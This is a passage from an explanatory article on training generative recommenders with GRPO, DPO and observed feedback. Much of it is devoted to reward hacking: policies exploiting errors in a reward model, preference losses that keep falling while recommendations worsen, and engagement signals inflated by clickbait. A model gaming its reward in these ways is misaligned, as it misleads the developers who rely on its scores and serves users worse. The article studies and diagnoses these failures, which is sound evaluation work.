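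This reward reflects the policy's confidence in each wrong item only relative to the other wrong items in the group. Probabilities of 0.0030, 0.0005 and 0.0005 would give exactly the same rewards as probabilities a hundred times higher. Some of the items counted as wrong may also be good recommendations, and this reward penalises the most plausible ones most heavily.

UGR also gives more weight to users whose logged item the policy ranks low. In groups of 16, the weight is 0 if the logged item comes first, 0.2 if it comes fourth and 1 if the group doesn't contain it. When the logged item is missing, a matching reward provides no training signal, but UGR still provides one, based only on the policy's probabilities. GRPO then lowers the probabilities of the more likely items and raises those of the less likely ones, regardless of what the user thinks of them. This evens out the probabilities,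 which may help explain why UGR kept generating varied candidates, while those generated under equal weights gradually became less varied.

A third component trains the model to give a confidence score after each recommendation. The score should be higher for the logged item than for other items, especially those with a different first token. The table shows HR@10 for an 8-billion-parameter model as the researchers added each component.

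| Training | Office products | Industrial products | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 15.63% | 13.78% | 4.23% |
| GRPO with matching reward | 14.85% | 13.03% | 4.05% |
| GRPO with confidence-weighted reward | 15.22% | 13.38% | 4.24% |
| The same, with more weight on hard cases | 15.79% | 13.49% | 4.54% |
| All three components | 15.98% | 13.93% | 4.73% |

The confidence-weighted reward was better than the matching reward, but on two of the three datasets it was still worse than no reinforcement learning. Putting more weight on hard cases helped on all three. The full method beat supervised training by 0.15 to 0.50 percentage points.

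Reordering the office-products recommendations by confidence score raised NDCG@10 from 12.31% to 12.45%. Accuracy also rose steadily as the researchers excluded the requests with the lowest confidence. A platform could use another recommender for those requests. But the score measures how well an item fits the log, so it can't detect a video that people reliably click on and regret.

### JD.com's test of when to use the reward

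*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaGRPO, a method from the Chinese online retailer JD.com that combines the policy's confidence with a check on the reward model. The reward is the click prediction of a ranking model already in use on the platform. The model's AUC is about 0.76, so it scores a clicked item above an unclicked one about 76% of the time.

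Every training example contributes a supervised loss. GRPO also applies if the example passes two tests:

1. The example must be hard for the policy. The policy samples 50 items, and the system ranks them together with the logged item by probability per token. The logged item must be below 16th place, outside roughly the top third.
2. The reward model must seem reliable for this user. The system adds five items that the policy generated for other users and ranks all 56 by predicted reward. The logged item must be in the top 16, and all five of the other users' items must be below 45th place.

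The loss for each example is then

supervised loss + λ × α × GRPO loss

where λ is a fixed weight and α is 1 if the example passes both tests and 0 otherwise. Suppose a user bought headphones that the policy ranked 30th and the reward model ranked 9th. If the reward model put the other users' items in the last five places, GRPO applies. If it put one of them in 20th place, it may not understand this user, and the example contributes only its supervised loss.

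The team trained on about 175,000 user histories from one week and tested on the following two weeks. These are the results at the end of training:

| Training | HR@10 | HR@50 | Invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 11.01% | 24.44% | 0.08% |
| GRPO only | 10.39% | 22.49% | 0.89% |
| GRPO and supervised loss, fixed mix | 11.06% | 24.14% | 0.59% |
| AdaGRPO, difficulty test only | 11.48% | 25.12% | 0.31% |
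| AdaGRPO, both tests | 11.63% | 25.43% | 0.27% |

GRPO alone raised the predicted click reward of the top ten items from 0.198 to 0.216, while accuracy fell and invalid outputs became eleven times as common. This fits the usual pattern of reward hacking, but unstable training probably caused part of the damage. The fixed mix reached a higher predicted reward, 0.239, without losing accuracy at HR@10, and a policy trained only to maximise that reward should have scored at least as high.

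AdaGRPO had the best final accuracy, but it did not fully prevent the decline. Its HR@10 peaked at 12.18% partway through training, and nearly half of its gain over supervised training had disappeared by the final step. Invalid outputs were still more than three times as common as before reinforcement learning.

### Does AdaGRPO find trustworthy rewards?

Xu and colleagues based the two tests on an experiment that used beam search to generate 50 candidates per user. They compared the logged item's average rank in the policy's ordering of the candidates with its average rank in the reward model's ordering.

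| Cases | Share of all cases | Policy's order | Reward model's order | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 15.8 | 15.3 | 0.5 |
| Hard for the policy | 42.2% | 30.1 | 18.7 | 11.4 |
| Hard, and reward model seems reliable | 11.6% | Not reported | Not reported | 23.2 |

They conclude that the reward model has almost no influence overall but gives strong guidance on hard cases. Their selection of those cases exaggerates the effect. A hard case is one where the policy ranked the logged item low, so almost any other order will move it up. A random order would put it near place 25 on average, a gain of about five places without any information about the user. The reward model's average of 18.7 is clearly better, so it does provide useful information, but roughly 40% of the apparent gain comes from the selection.

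The same effect works in reverse for easy cases, where the averages in the table imply that the reward model moved the logged item from about 5th place down to about 13th. Over all cases, the policy and the reward model are about equally good at placing the logged item. When two rankers are equally good but make different mistakes, each will appear to help in cases where the other does badly.

Selection explains even more of the gain in the last row. That row includes only cases where the logged item is outside the policy's top third and inside the reward model's top third. If the item ranked about 30th on average in the policy's order and was spread evenly over the top 16 places in the reward model's, the gain would be about 21 places. The reported gain of 23.2 is only slightly larger, so it is almost no evidence of whether the reliability test works.

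A reward model can also pass the reliability test fairly easily while overrating popular items that look plausible for this user, because the items generated for other users are often obviously unsuitable. The logged item also doesn't have to be among the 50 sampled items that GRPO compares. The reward model could rank the logged item 16th, pass the test, and then train the policy to favour the items ranked higher.

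The final results offer better evidence, but they mostly support the difficulty test. That test alone accounts for about three quarters of AdaGRPO's improvement in HR@10 over the fixed mix and nearly 90% of its reduction in invalid outputs. In UGR, putting less weight on easy cases also helped, without any learned reward model. The two studies reasonably support limiting reinforcement learning on examples that the policy already handles well, but their support for detecting unreliable rewards is weaker.

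AdaGRPO may also work partly because it applies GRPO less often. Xu and colleagues don't report a run that applied GRPO to an equally large random selection of examples. They did tune the weight of GRPO in the fixed mix, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. They also don't report a run that continued supervised training on the same week's data without a reward, so some of the gain could come from the fresh data.

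Another of their analyses doesn't match the main results. They divided the test cases into five equal groups by difficulty and reported HR@10 for each.

| Difficulty | Fixed mix | AdaGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest fifth | 24.31% | 24.16% |
| Second | 12.83% | 12.90% |
| Third | 8.47% | 8.64% |
| Fourth | 5.21% | 5.38% |
| Hardest fifth | 2.48% | 2.49% |
| Average of the five | 10.66% | 10.71% |

Because the groups are equal in size, their averages should match the overall results of 11.06% and 11.63%. Both averages are lower, and they put AdaGRPO's advantage at 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.57. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The differences it prints between the two methods are also ten times too small, such as 0.017 where the percentages differ by 0.17. The size of AdaGRPO's advantage over a fixed mix is therefore uncertain.

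JD.com also tested both methods on live traffic, each against the production system in use at the time. The fixed mix ran from 1 to 15 March and AdaGRPO from 24 to 31 March.

| Measure | Fixed mix | AdaGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Effective item page views | +0.09% | +0.43% |
| Click-through rate | −0.09% | +0.27% |
| Time spent | +0.01% | +0.23% |
| Product categories shown | +0.14% | +0.25% |
| Product categories clicked | +0.16% | +0.28% |

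All of AdaGRPO's gains over the production system were statistically significant, while the fixed mix had significant gains only in the two category measures. The wider range of categories suggests that AdaGRPO did not achieve its gains by pushing a few popular kinds of product. But Xu and colleagues stress that the tests ran at different times against different controls, so they can't show that AdaGRPO is better than the fixed mix.

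The small training set was partly a precaution against reward hacking. When the team enlarged it under standard GRPO, HR@10 dropped sharply as the policy exploited errors in the reward model. The researchers say they are still working on a robust remedy. Using several months of data caused a separate problem, because users' interests and the catalogue had changed. JD.com's supervised training sets contain around 100 million histories, nearly 600 times as many as AdaGRPO's. Xu and colleagues leave open whether their method can handle longer training.

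## Training on observed feedback without a reward model

Developers can avoid a reward model's errors by training the recommender directly on users' real feedback about items the platform has already shown. However, the recommender then learns only from items that an earlier system selected.

### Giving well-liked items more weight

Exponential reward weighting trains the model to reproduce logged choices, as ordinary supervised training does, but multiplies the loss for each choice by exp(r/λ), where r is the reward the platform observed and λ is a number the developer sets. Chidambaram and colleagues adapted this older idea to generative recommenders and derived the weight from a familiar goal.

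They maximise the average reward with a KL penalty, as reinforcement learning often does, but the penalty keeps the policy π close to π_log, the distribution of choices in the log, instead of the supervised model. If λ is the penalty's weight, the best policy is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_log(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ)

The recommender then has to imitate π*. Nobody has data from π*, but the log contains samples from π_log, and the two differ only by the factor exp(r/λ) and a constant for each user. Giving each logged example that factor as its weight makes the log stand in for samples from π*. The loss is the sum over all examples of

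−exp(r/λ) × log π(y | x)

This method requires neither a reward model nor the probability that the old system would show each item. Some other methods of correcting for the old system's choices need that probability, which is hard to work out when the system is a pipeline of several models.

A smaller λ makes the policy less cautious. Suppose users with a certain history chose film A 40% of the time and gave it three stars, and chose film B 10% of the time and gave it five. The table shows how strongly each kind of training favours B.

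| Training | Weight of a 5-star example relative to a 3-star one | B's probability relative to A's |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1 | 0.25 |
| Weight equal to the rating | 1.7 | 0.42 |
| Exponential, λ = 2 | 2.7 | 0.68 |
| Exponential, λ = 1 | 7.4 | 1.85 |
| Exponential, λ = 0.5 | 54.6 | 13.6 |

Weighting by the rating leaves the more popular film well ahead. The ratio between those weights also depends on where the scale starts, and would rise from 1.7 to 2 if the same ratings ran from 0 to 4. The ratio between exponential weights depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Exponential weights are also always positive. A negative weight would train the model to avoid a logged item and shift probability to items that users never chose, which they typically like less.

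Because the constant for each user drops out of the loss, users who give higher ratings get more weight. At λ = 1, someone who gives every film five stars counts 7.4 times as much as someone who gives every film three. This doesn't change the ideal policy for either of them, but a model that can't fit everyone will fit the generous rater better. Subtracting each user's average rating first would reduce the imbalance.

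Chidambaram and colleagues compared both kinds of weighting with plain imitation. These are the relative gains in NDCG@10:

| Dataset | Weight equal to the rating | Exponential weight |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | +10.2% | +12.3% |
| MovieLens-20M | +5.4% | +9.1% |
| Amazon Books | +6.4% | +8.5% |

On MovieLens-1M, the exponential version put the right film in the top ten in about 415 of 1,530 test cases, compared with 399 for the simpler weights and 368 for imitation. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the ratings at all, not from the exponential. On the Netflix data, however, NDCG@10 was more than twice as high with exponential weights as with the simpler ones. Chidambaram and colleagues don't explain why the gain was so much larger there.

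The test also favours the method, because the test cases from the public datasets include only highly rated items, and weighting by reward steers the policy towards such items. The study doesn't compare the method with the obvious alternative of dropping the low-rated examples and imitating the rest, which needs no λ.

### How much the theory guarantees

On all three public datasets, accuracy was highest with λ between about 0.5 and 1 and fell on either side. Chidambaram and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which a large λ makes the policy almost the same as imitation and a small one makes it overreact to noise in the ratings.

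They also prove a limit on the damage that noise can do. They assume that each observed reward equals the true reward plus a random error that averages zero and has a spread of about σ. With N items, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's average true reward for a given user is below that of the log by at most

2σ√(2 log(2N/δ))

MovieLens-20M has 26,744 films. If σ is half a star and δ is 0.05, the limit on the loss is about 5.3 stars. No policy could lose that much on a five-star scale, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The limit would still be 4.1 stars with only 100 films, so the size of the catalogue is not the main reason. To guarantee a loss of no more than half a star on MovieLens-20M, the noise would have to be below about 0.05 stars.

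A second theorem includes λ. If ε is half of the limit above and true rewards lie between 0 and R, the loss is at most

R × (exp(2ε/λ) − 1)

With the same numbers and λ = 1, the bound allows a loss of nearly 1,000 stars. Reducing that to less than half a star would require a λ of about 55, which would give a five-star example less than 4% more weight than a three-star one. Training would then be practically imitation, and λ would be far from the values that worked best. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be very loose and recommend choosing λ by validation.

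Accuracy may also fall at small λ because the weighting in effect discards most of the training data, which would happen even if the ratings contained no noise. At λ = 0.1, a five-star example has about 22,000 times the weight of a four-star one, so the model in effect trains only on five-star ratings.

Small values of λ also favour items that divide opinion. Suppose half of similar users give a film five stars and half give it two, while all of them give another film four. The first film has the lower average, 3.5, but at λ = 0.5 its examples carry 3.7 times as much weight on average. At λ = 2, the two films' average weights are about equal. If ratings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, exponential weighting has the same effect as adding σ²/(2λ) to the item's average reward. The uncertainty penalties described earlier subtract a term of the same form, but in those penalties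 σ is the disagreement between reward models.

### Where the immunity to reward hacking ends

Chidambaram and colleagues describe exponential weighting as "immune to reward hacking". This is true of hacking that exploits errors in a reward model, because the training doesn't use one. The method also avoided the collapse in accuracy that they saw with PPO and DPO.

Like Kuaishou's watch-time reward, the method doesn't protect against feedback that is itself misleading. If the reward is minutes watched and λ is 1, a disappointing video that holds people for five minutes gets 7.4 times the weight of an honest one that holds them for three. The theorems exclude this case by assuming that errors in the feedback average to zero. Clickbait and accidental taps push the reward in one direction, so collecting more of the same feedback doesn't cancel the errors.

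The method limits how far misleading feedback can move the policy in one round. With ratings from 1 to 5 and λ = 1, the probability of one item relative to another can change by a factor of at most 55. But a platform usually retrains on logs that its newest policy helped to create, and then the factors multiply, so the limit loosens with every round. Two rounds at λ = 1 have the same effect as one round at the less cautious setting of λ = 0.5.

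### Kuaishou's comparison of predicted and observed rewards

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* compares three versions of Kuaishou's recommender on live traffic. One trains on a reward model's scores, another on the observed watch-time reward that adjusts for video length, and the third on both. The table shows changes relative to the previous system, OneRec-V1.

| Measure | Reward model | Observed feedback | Both |
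|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app, Kuaishou | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Time in app, Kuaishou Lite | +0.163% | +0.213% | +0.207% |
| Video views, Kuaishou | +0.505% | +0.647% | +0.647% |
| Likes, Kuaishou | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Follows, Kuaishou | +7.3% | +2.0% | +8.5% |
| Comments, Kuaishou | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Comments, Kuaishou Lite | +11.3% | +4.0% | +7.0% |

OneRec-V1 also trained on a reward model, so the first column mainly shows the benefit of a new model architecture. The difference between the columns shows the effect of the reward. For time in the app, observed feedback beat the reward model by 0.03 percentage points in the main app and 0.05 in Kuaishou Lite. Both differences are below the 0.1% that the OneRec team has treated as significant.

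The results also vary between experiments. The team tested the observed-feedback version twice, with what it describes as the same settings. Comments in the main app rose by 6.4% in one experiment and 0.9% in the other. Time in Kuaishou Lite rose by 0.353% and 0.213%, a larger gap than any between the three rewards, so the ranking by time in the app is not reliable. The reward model's lead in comments is probably real, since it is at least nine percentage points in the main app whichever experiment we use.

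The comparison therefore shows the effect of different objectives more than a reduction in reward hacking. The reward model combines predictions of many kinds of behaviour, while the observed reward depends almost entirely on watch time. Each version did best on roughly what its reward measured, and the team explains the results the same way. If the policy trained on the reward model had been exploiting that model's errors, we would expect real users to respond less, but they liked, followed and commented more.

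Observed feedback is easier to collect, an advantage not reflected in these figures. To use the reward model, Kuaishou has to generate and score extra videos, which is practical for only 1% of users. It collects watch times from all users without this extra work. Kuaishou's deployed version uses only observed feedback, to keep the system simple.

### Learning from the system's own recommendations

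A recommender that trains on observed feedback needs data on how people respond to its own recommendations. OneRec-V1 initially served so little traffic that nearly all its logged examples came from the old cascade. Once OneRec served a quarter of the traffic, the team could test adding examples from its own recommendations while keeping the total number of examples about the same. Both versions used the watch-time reward, and the changes are again relative to OneRec-V1.

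| Measure, Kuaishou | Old system's recommendations only | OneRec's recommendations included |
|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.165% | +0.227% |
| Watch time | +1.054% | +0.648% |
| Video views | −0.901% | +0.716% |
| Likes | −0.186% | +2.897% |
| Comments | −4.982% | +6.392% |
| Shares | −2.162% | +3.426% |

Training only on the old system's recommendations raised watch time but lowered views, comments and shares. Kuaishou had seen a similar trade-off between watch time and views when it trained on predicted viewing alone. Adding OneRec's own recommendations to the training data reversed these losses with no change to the reward. Watch time per view, which had been about 2% above OneRec-V1's, fell back to OneRec-V1's level. The pattern was similar in Kuaishou Lite, where views went from 2.2% below OneRec-V1's to 0.6% above.

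A likely reason is that the old system's log contains little feedback on the videos that OneRec favours most. If OneRec overrates a video that the old system rarely showed, training on the old log can't correct the mistake. When OneRec shows the video itself and people leave early, those viewings fall outside the top quarter that earns a reward, so training stops promoting the video.

Training on videos that users dislike, which get an advantage of −1, can cause very large updates. PPO and GRPO need the probability that an item had when the system chose it. Kuaishou can't calculate this for videos that the old cascade chose, so it uses the current probability instead. The ratio of new to old probability is then exactly 1, so clipping doesn't limit the update. In the usual formula, the update is proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability of the disliked token. If p is 0.001, the factor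 is 1,000, even though the model was already very unlikely to choose that token.

The team's algorithm, gradient-bounded policy optimization (GBPO), replaces the factor for these examples with 1/(1 − p), which is 1.001 in this case. The less likely a disliked token already is, the smaller the update, which should also weaken the squeezing effect.

Relying on the system's own recommendations disadvantages new videos. In a separate test, OneRec-V2 handled every request in a group that received 1% of traffic. Likes, comments and shares rose by 13% to 31% across the two apps, but views of newly uploaded videos fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in Kuaishou Lite. Cluster density, which presumably measures how similar the recommended videos are, rose by 11.7% and 7.9%, respectively.

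Observed feedback could easily contribute to such a decline, because an unwatched video can't earn a reward. The test doesn't isolate that cause, since OneRec-V2 also has a different architecture. The team calls the trends concerning, and a platform that tracked only likes and time in the app would have missed them.

### Observed feedback in shopping search

Kuaishou has also removed the separate reward model from its shopping search, where the system generates product IDs in response to a query. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OneSearch-V2*, explain that the old reward model learned from a narrow sample of past behaviour and was open to reward hacking. The new reward for each generated product is the sum of three parts:

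- a relevance grade from 0 to 3
- a score between 0 and 1 based on observed click-through rates
- a fixed bonus if the user clicked on the product or bought it

Only the last two come from users' behaviour. The relevance grade comes from the platform's existing relevance system, so a policy could still exploit products that this system grades too highly. The paper gives the bonuses as 3 for a purchase and 4 for a click, but it says purchases should count for more, so the two numbers are probably swapped.

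OneSearch-V2 also changes how training assigns credit within an ID. GRPO gives every token in an ID the same advantage, even if only the last is wrong. OneSearch-V2 compares each token with the IDs of products the user clicked on or bought, and reduces the update for tokens that follow a mistake. If the first token already points to the wrong category, learning which product to choose within that category is of little use.

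The next table shows the hit rates on one day of searches, with 7,229 purchases and 30,000 clicks.

| Training | HR@10, purchases | HR@10, clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 22.14% | 24.71% |
| Earlier reward system | 22.21% | 25.38% |
| GRPO with the new reward | 22.48% | 24.81% |
| The same, with separate credit for each token | 22.65% | 24.98% |
| DPO on logged behaviour, then the method above | 23.14% | 25.68% |

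Used alone, the new reward did slightly better than the old system on purchases, by about 32 of the 7,229, and worse on clicks. The full system did best on both, but it adds a DPO stage on logged behaviour, so its lead doesn't come from the new reward alone.

In live tests, the team compared versions with and without the new preference training against the previous search system. Adding the training raised the gain in orders from 1.57% to 2.11% and the gain in buyers from 1.50% to 2.07%, but lowered the gain in the share of result pages with a click from 1.42% to 1.17%.

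People also judged 3,200 pairs of queries and products. Relevance improved by 1.01% without preference training and by 1.65% with it. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that relevance got worse. Human judgments are a useful check here because a policy that had only exploited the automatic relevance grades should not have been rated well by people.

Unlike OneRec-V2's results, those for new products in search were encouraging. The click-through rate rose by 6.16% for recently listed products with no previous interactions, compared with 4.81% for best-sellers. However, a higher click-through rate doesn't show whether the system displayed new products more often, and how often they were displayed was the problem with new videos.

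A simple additive reward is easy to adjust, but adjustments can also make it misleading. During a shopping festival, the team added 1 to the relevance grade of new merchants' products to help those merchants. The products moved up the results, as intended, but the "relevance" reward now partly measured who was selling the product. A policy trained on it would learn to show less relevant products from new merchants.

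### Making the desired behaviour an input

In *OxygenREC-v2*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) at JD.com label each logged product with the strongest action the user took (a click, an addition to the basket or an order). The recommender receives this label before it generates the product's ID, so it learns which products go with which action. Training leaves out products the user only saw and gives more weight to more valuable actions. When serving users, the platform supplies the label it wants, such as "click" on a page for browsing or "order" on the basket page.

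The label affects what the model generates. With the "order" label, the top 512 candidates contained 53.0% of the products that users later ordered but only 34.5% of those they clicked on. Switching to the "click" label lowered the share of ordered products found by nearly five percentage points. The platform can therefore change the balance between clicks and orders for each page without retraining, whereas a weighted reward builds a fixed balance into the policy.

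In a second stage of training, the model generates several lists of products for a user. The system scores each list by how many of its ID tokens match the products the user chose in the logged data, and training then promotes the highest-scoring list.

The other addition is a teacher, which is the same model given some of the products that the user chose next, so it can predict more accurately. The recommender learns to match the teacher's predictions without access to those future choices. Applying one loss only to the 20% of tokens where the teacher was most certain, and another only to the 20% where it was least certain, gave a higher HR@1 (5.64%) than applying both losses to every token (5.42%).

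Tang and colleagues compared their system with a version trained on a reward model and with versions that lacked some of the new components.

| Training | HR@1 | HR@512 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model, pre-training only | 4.62% | 43.24% |
| Previous model, then a reward model | 5.54% | 43.09% |
| New model, supervised training only | 5.52% | 43.65% |
| The same, with the matching reward | 5.64% | 43.65% |
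| The same, with the matching reward and the teacher | 5.64% | 44.14% |

The paper concludes that building behaviour into the generator works better than an external reward model, because only the paper's own system improved both the top of the list and the full set of candidates. But supervised training without any reward achieved 0.90 of the 1.02 percentage points gained in HR@1. The version with the reward model also lacked the behaviour labels, and no version had both, so the table can't show that the reward model was the weak part.

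The matching reward improved only the first recommendation, while the teacher improved only the long list. This fits earlier experiments in which matching rewards helped the top of the list but had little effect on the rest or made it worse.

JD.com ran six live tests, but only one covered the second stage. In that test, sales value rose by 4.25%, which was barely significant (p = 0.048), and the changes in click rate and purchase rate were not significant. The evidence for the behaviour labels is stronger. In the other five tests, which also introduced whole-list generation, the purchase rate rose significantly each time, by 1.6% to 4.4%, while the click rate changed significantly in only one. Shoppers bought more without clicking more, so the gains did not come from attracting clicks that led to no purchase. The tests lasted five to eight days and did not measure returned goods.

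### When preference training improves only its own objective

DPO can also learn from logged behaviour without a separate reward model, by treating the item a user chose as preferred and other items as rejected. It still has an implicit reward, which is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of an item's probability under the trained model to its probability under the frozen reference model, so an item whose probability has doubled has a reward of 0.69β. This reward measures how the model has changed, and it reflects what users want only through the choice of preferred and rejected items.

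*Mitigating Reward Hacking in LLM-based Recommendation* (ICML 2026) reports that recommenders trained on preferences sometimes kept improving on their training objective while their recommendations stopped improving or got worse. The paper attributes this to training that focuses too much on a small set of comparisons. Its method, SIRIUS, adds learning signals to help the model tell relevant items from irrelevant ones, and it improved recommendations on several benchmarks.

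Training on more rejected items per example doesn't always help, though. In *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied DMPO, a version of DPO that compares the chosen item with the average of several rejected ones. They trained a language model to pick the right artist from 21 candidates for users of the music service LastFM. The model was right 62.2% of the time after training with one rejected item per example and 63.3% with three, but only 58.5% with 15, even though the training loss kept falling.

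This can happen because the loss depends on the average gap between the chosen item and the rejected ones. Suppose an example has 15 rejected items. The model already gives 14 of them very low probability but wrongly ranks the last one above the item the user chose. Lowering the log-probability of each of those 14 by 1 widens the average gap by 14/15, or 0.93. If the gap started at zero and β is 1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.33. The wrong item still ranks first, so the user sees no improvement. Lowering the wrong item's log-probability by 1 would widen the gap by only 0.07.

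Hu and colleagues found signs of this in training. The share of rejected items that the model ranked at least as high as the chosen one rose from 6.3% to 7.6% while the loss fell. That share should have fallen if training had been teaching the model to correct its mistakes.

The proposed remedy, DynamicPO, trains only on the rejected items that the model ranks above the chosen one. If there are none, it sorts the rejected items into three groups by probability and uses the most probable group. It also adjusts β for each item. With 15 rejected items, accuracy rose from 58.5% to 66.6%. Selecting the items mattered more than adjusting β, as accuracy was 65.9% without the adjustment and 58.8% without the selection. A much simpler rule, always using the three most probable rejected items, achieved most of the gain, with 64.9% accuracy.

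The LastFM test set has only about 120 users, so the fall from 63.3% to 58.5% is a difference of roughly six users. DynamicPO's gains are more convincing because it also beat DMPO on larger datasets of books and video games and with two other language models.

Another variant, S-DPO, probably gives less weight to items the model has already rejected. Its accuracy on LastFM rose steadily, from 63.9% with one rejected item to 67.5% with 19. But when Tan and colleagues trained a recommender with S-DPO on Amazon's industrial products, the gap in implicit reward between chosen and rejected items didn't track NDCG@10, so the objective isn't always a reliable guide to quality.

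The log can also contain patterns that hold only under the conditions in which the platform collected it. During a holiday sale, for example, people may buy gifts that have little to do with their own tastes. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) found that DPO can amplify such spurious correlations and make recommendations worse. Removing the reward model would not remove this error, because it comes from real purchases in the log.

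## What offline and live tests can show

Offline and live tests each detect some forms of reward hacking and miss others, because a test can't reveal a flaw in the reward if it has the same flaw. A policy that exploits a reward model scores well when that same model evaluates it, and a policy that promotes clickbait scores well in a live test that counts clicks.

### Scores from the reward model

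Developers can score a new policy with the reward model without showing anything to users. A higher score means that the policy earns more reward, but it doesn't show whether the policy does so by exploiting the model's errors. If the model overrates a group of videos by 10 percentage points, training shifts the policy towards those videos, and the test overrates them by the same amount.

The score is more useful when developers report each part of a composite reward separately. If predicted clicks rise while predicted likes fall, they can see that the weights favour clicks too strongly. Separate reporting doesn't help if the predictions are wrong.

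ByteDance's team also tested its reward model before relying on it. In *OneTrans-GSR*, the model's predicted total clicks for logged pages matched the observed total, whereas a simpler design that added up predictions for single items gave 9% too many. The model's scores changed when the team swapped the first and last items on each page, which showed that they depended on item order. But no user had seen the rearranged pages, so the team couldn't check whether the new scores were right. The same problem applies to any new page that a trained policy produces.

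### Choices in the log

The hit rate doesn't depend on the reward model, so it can help expose a policy that exploits that model. The usual warning sign is a predicted reward that rises while the hit rate falls. But the hit rate tends to underrate policies, because it counts a good recommendation as a mistake if the old system never showed that item to the user.

Suppose a platform randomly picks 90 of 100 similar users to see video A and shows the other 10 video B. If 40% of the users shown A watch it and 70% of those shown B do, the log contains 43 viewings to test on.

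| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Users shown the video | 90 | 10 |
| Users who watched it | 36 | 7 |
| Hit rate of a policy that always recommends it | 84% | 16% |
| Viewers if all 100 users were shown it | 40 | 70 |

A developer who relied on the hit rate would choose A, although B would get 30 more viewers. Inverse propensity weighting corrects this error by dividing each video's viewings by the share of users who were shown it, which gives 36/0.9 = 40 for A and 7/0.1 = 70 for B. The method requires the platform to know how likely it was to show each video, and it can be imprecise. If two fewer people had watched B, its estimate would have dropped from 70 to 50. If the platform had never shown B, its hit rate would be zero and no correction would be possible.

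A lower hit rate doesn't prove reward hacking, because the policy may have found better items. A higher hit rate doesn't prove that the policy benefits users either, since recommending clickbait counts as a hit if the old system promoted it and people clicked on it.

*GenRec* (2026), which describes a recommender for JD.com's home page, shows how offline measures can conflict. Without the team's gating mechanism, GRPO raised the reward for the top ten items from 0.152 to 0.161 and cut invalid outputs from 4.96% to 1.75%. But the hit rate (HR@50) fell from 71.9% to 69.8%. With the gate, GRPO raised HR@50 to 72.5% but also raised invalid outputs to 6.03%. A developer who checked only the reward and the invalid outputs would have preferred the version with the lower hit rate.

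HR@10 covers only the top ten items, so it can't reveal damage further down a long candidate list, such as the losses in hit@500 that Chen and colleagues found.

### Counting invalid and repeated items

Counting invalid outputs and different items can reveal the squeezing effect or a policy that recommends the same few products to everyone, even when the hit rate barely changes. These counts don't measure whether users welcome the variety, since a recommender that picked items at random would also do very well on diversity.

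A problem can also show up in one diversity measure but not in another. The ByteDance team measured category diversity, "fatigue" (repeatedly showing categories that the user hasn't clicked on) and "discovery" (the share of novel items). Without the extra generation rules, the new policy matched the old system's category diversity, but its fatigue was 3.4% higher and its discovery 2.5% lower. With the rules, fatigue was 7.7% below the old system's level, but discovery was still 1.5% lower. The team treats all three measures as proxies because none of them measures how users respond.

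### Predicted and live gains at ByteDance

An A/B test shows how people respond to the new policy's own recommendations, including items the old system would not have shown them. It can therefore detect reward-model errors that offline tests miss.

In ByteDance's live test, the policy trained with a single reward model had a higher predicted gain in sales value than the one trained with three, but its actual gain was little more than half as large. Choosing between them by predicted gain would therefore have selected the less effective policy.

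The single-model policy's predicted gain of 33.7% is in reward-model scores for single pages, while its actual gain of 1.41% is in sales. The team designed the scores to rank pages, not to estimate sales, so the two percentages could be very different even if no policy had exploited the reward model. The gap between them therefore doesn't measure over-optimisation.

The reversed order of the two policies is more informative than the size of either gap. The team considers the reversal consistent with over-optimisation, but uses the comparison only as a diagnostic for deployment because the two scoring methods differed in several ways.

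### What Kuaishou's no-cache test revealed

A live test can detect only changes in the outcomes it records, and the choice of outcomes mattered in Kuaishou's tests of OneRec-V2. The main test covered 5% of traffic for one week, but the new model answered only about a quarter of that group's requests. According to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, time spent rose by 0.467% in the main app and 0.741% in Kuaishou Lite compared with OneRec-V1. Likes, follows, comments, saves and shares rose by 2% to 8%. The published results for this test don't include views of new videos.

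Those views fell sharply in the separate test on 1% of traffic, in which the team disabled caching so that the new model answered every request. The paper doesn't give the length of this test.

| Measure | Kuaishou | Kuaishou Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.405% | +0.958% |
| Likes | +15.0% | +12.8% |
| Comments | +29.2% | +17.0% |
| Shares | +24.7% | +31.0% |
| Views of new videos | −44.7% | −36.7% |
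| Cluster density | +11.7% | +7.9% |

The team reports gains in interactions of 9.6% to 29.2%, although its table includes the 31.0% rise in shares. Time in the app changed by about as much as in the main test and did not reflect the losses for new videos. The team doesn't say whether it disabled caching for the comparison group, so fresher recommendations may explain part of the gains.

Even this test could understate the harm to new videos, because it covered only 1% of traffic and a new video could still get its first viewers from the other 99%. If every user had the new model, the platform would collect much less feedback on new videos. That could make them even harder to recommend, and creators might upload fewer.

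### When a longer test changes the answer

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a meeting where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities compared what they knew about short tests. They said tests typically last between three days and three months. Most agreed that a change that looks good at first rarely turns out to be harmful. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

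Changes to content quality are one of the exceptions, and reward hacking often involves low-quality content that still attracts engagement. Sigerson and colleagues list several cases in which the early result was misleading.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook weakened its ranking penalties for clickbait and other low-quality content for some users | Activity higher after one month, with impressions up about 0.4% | Activity lower after two years |
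| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent higher after a year |
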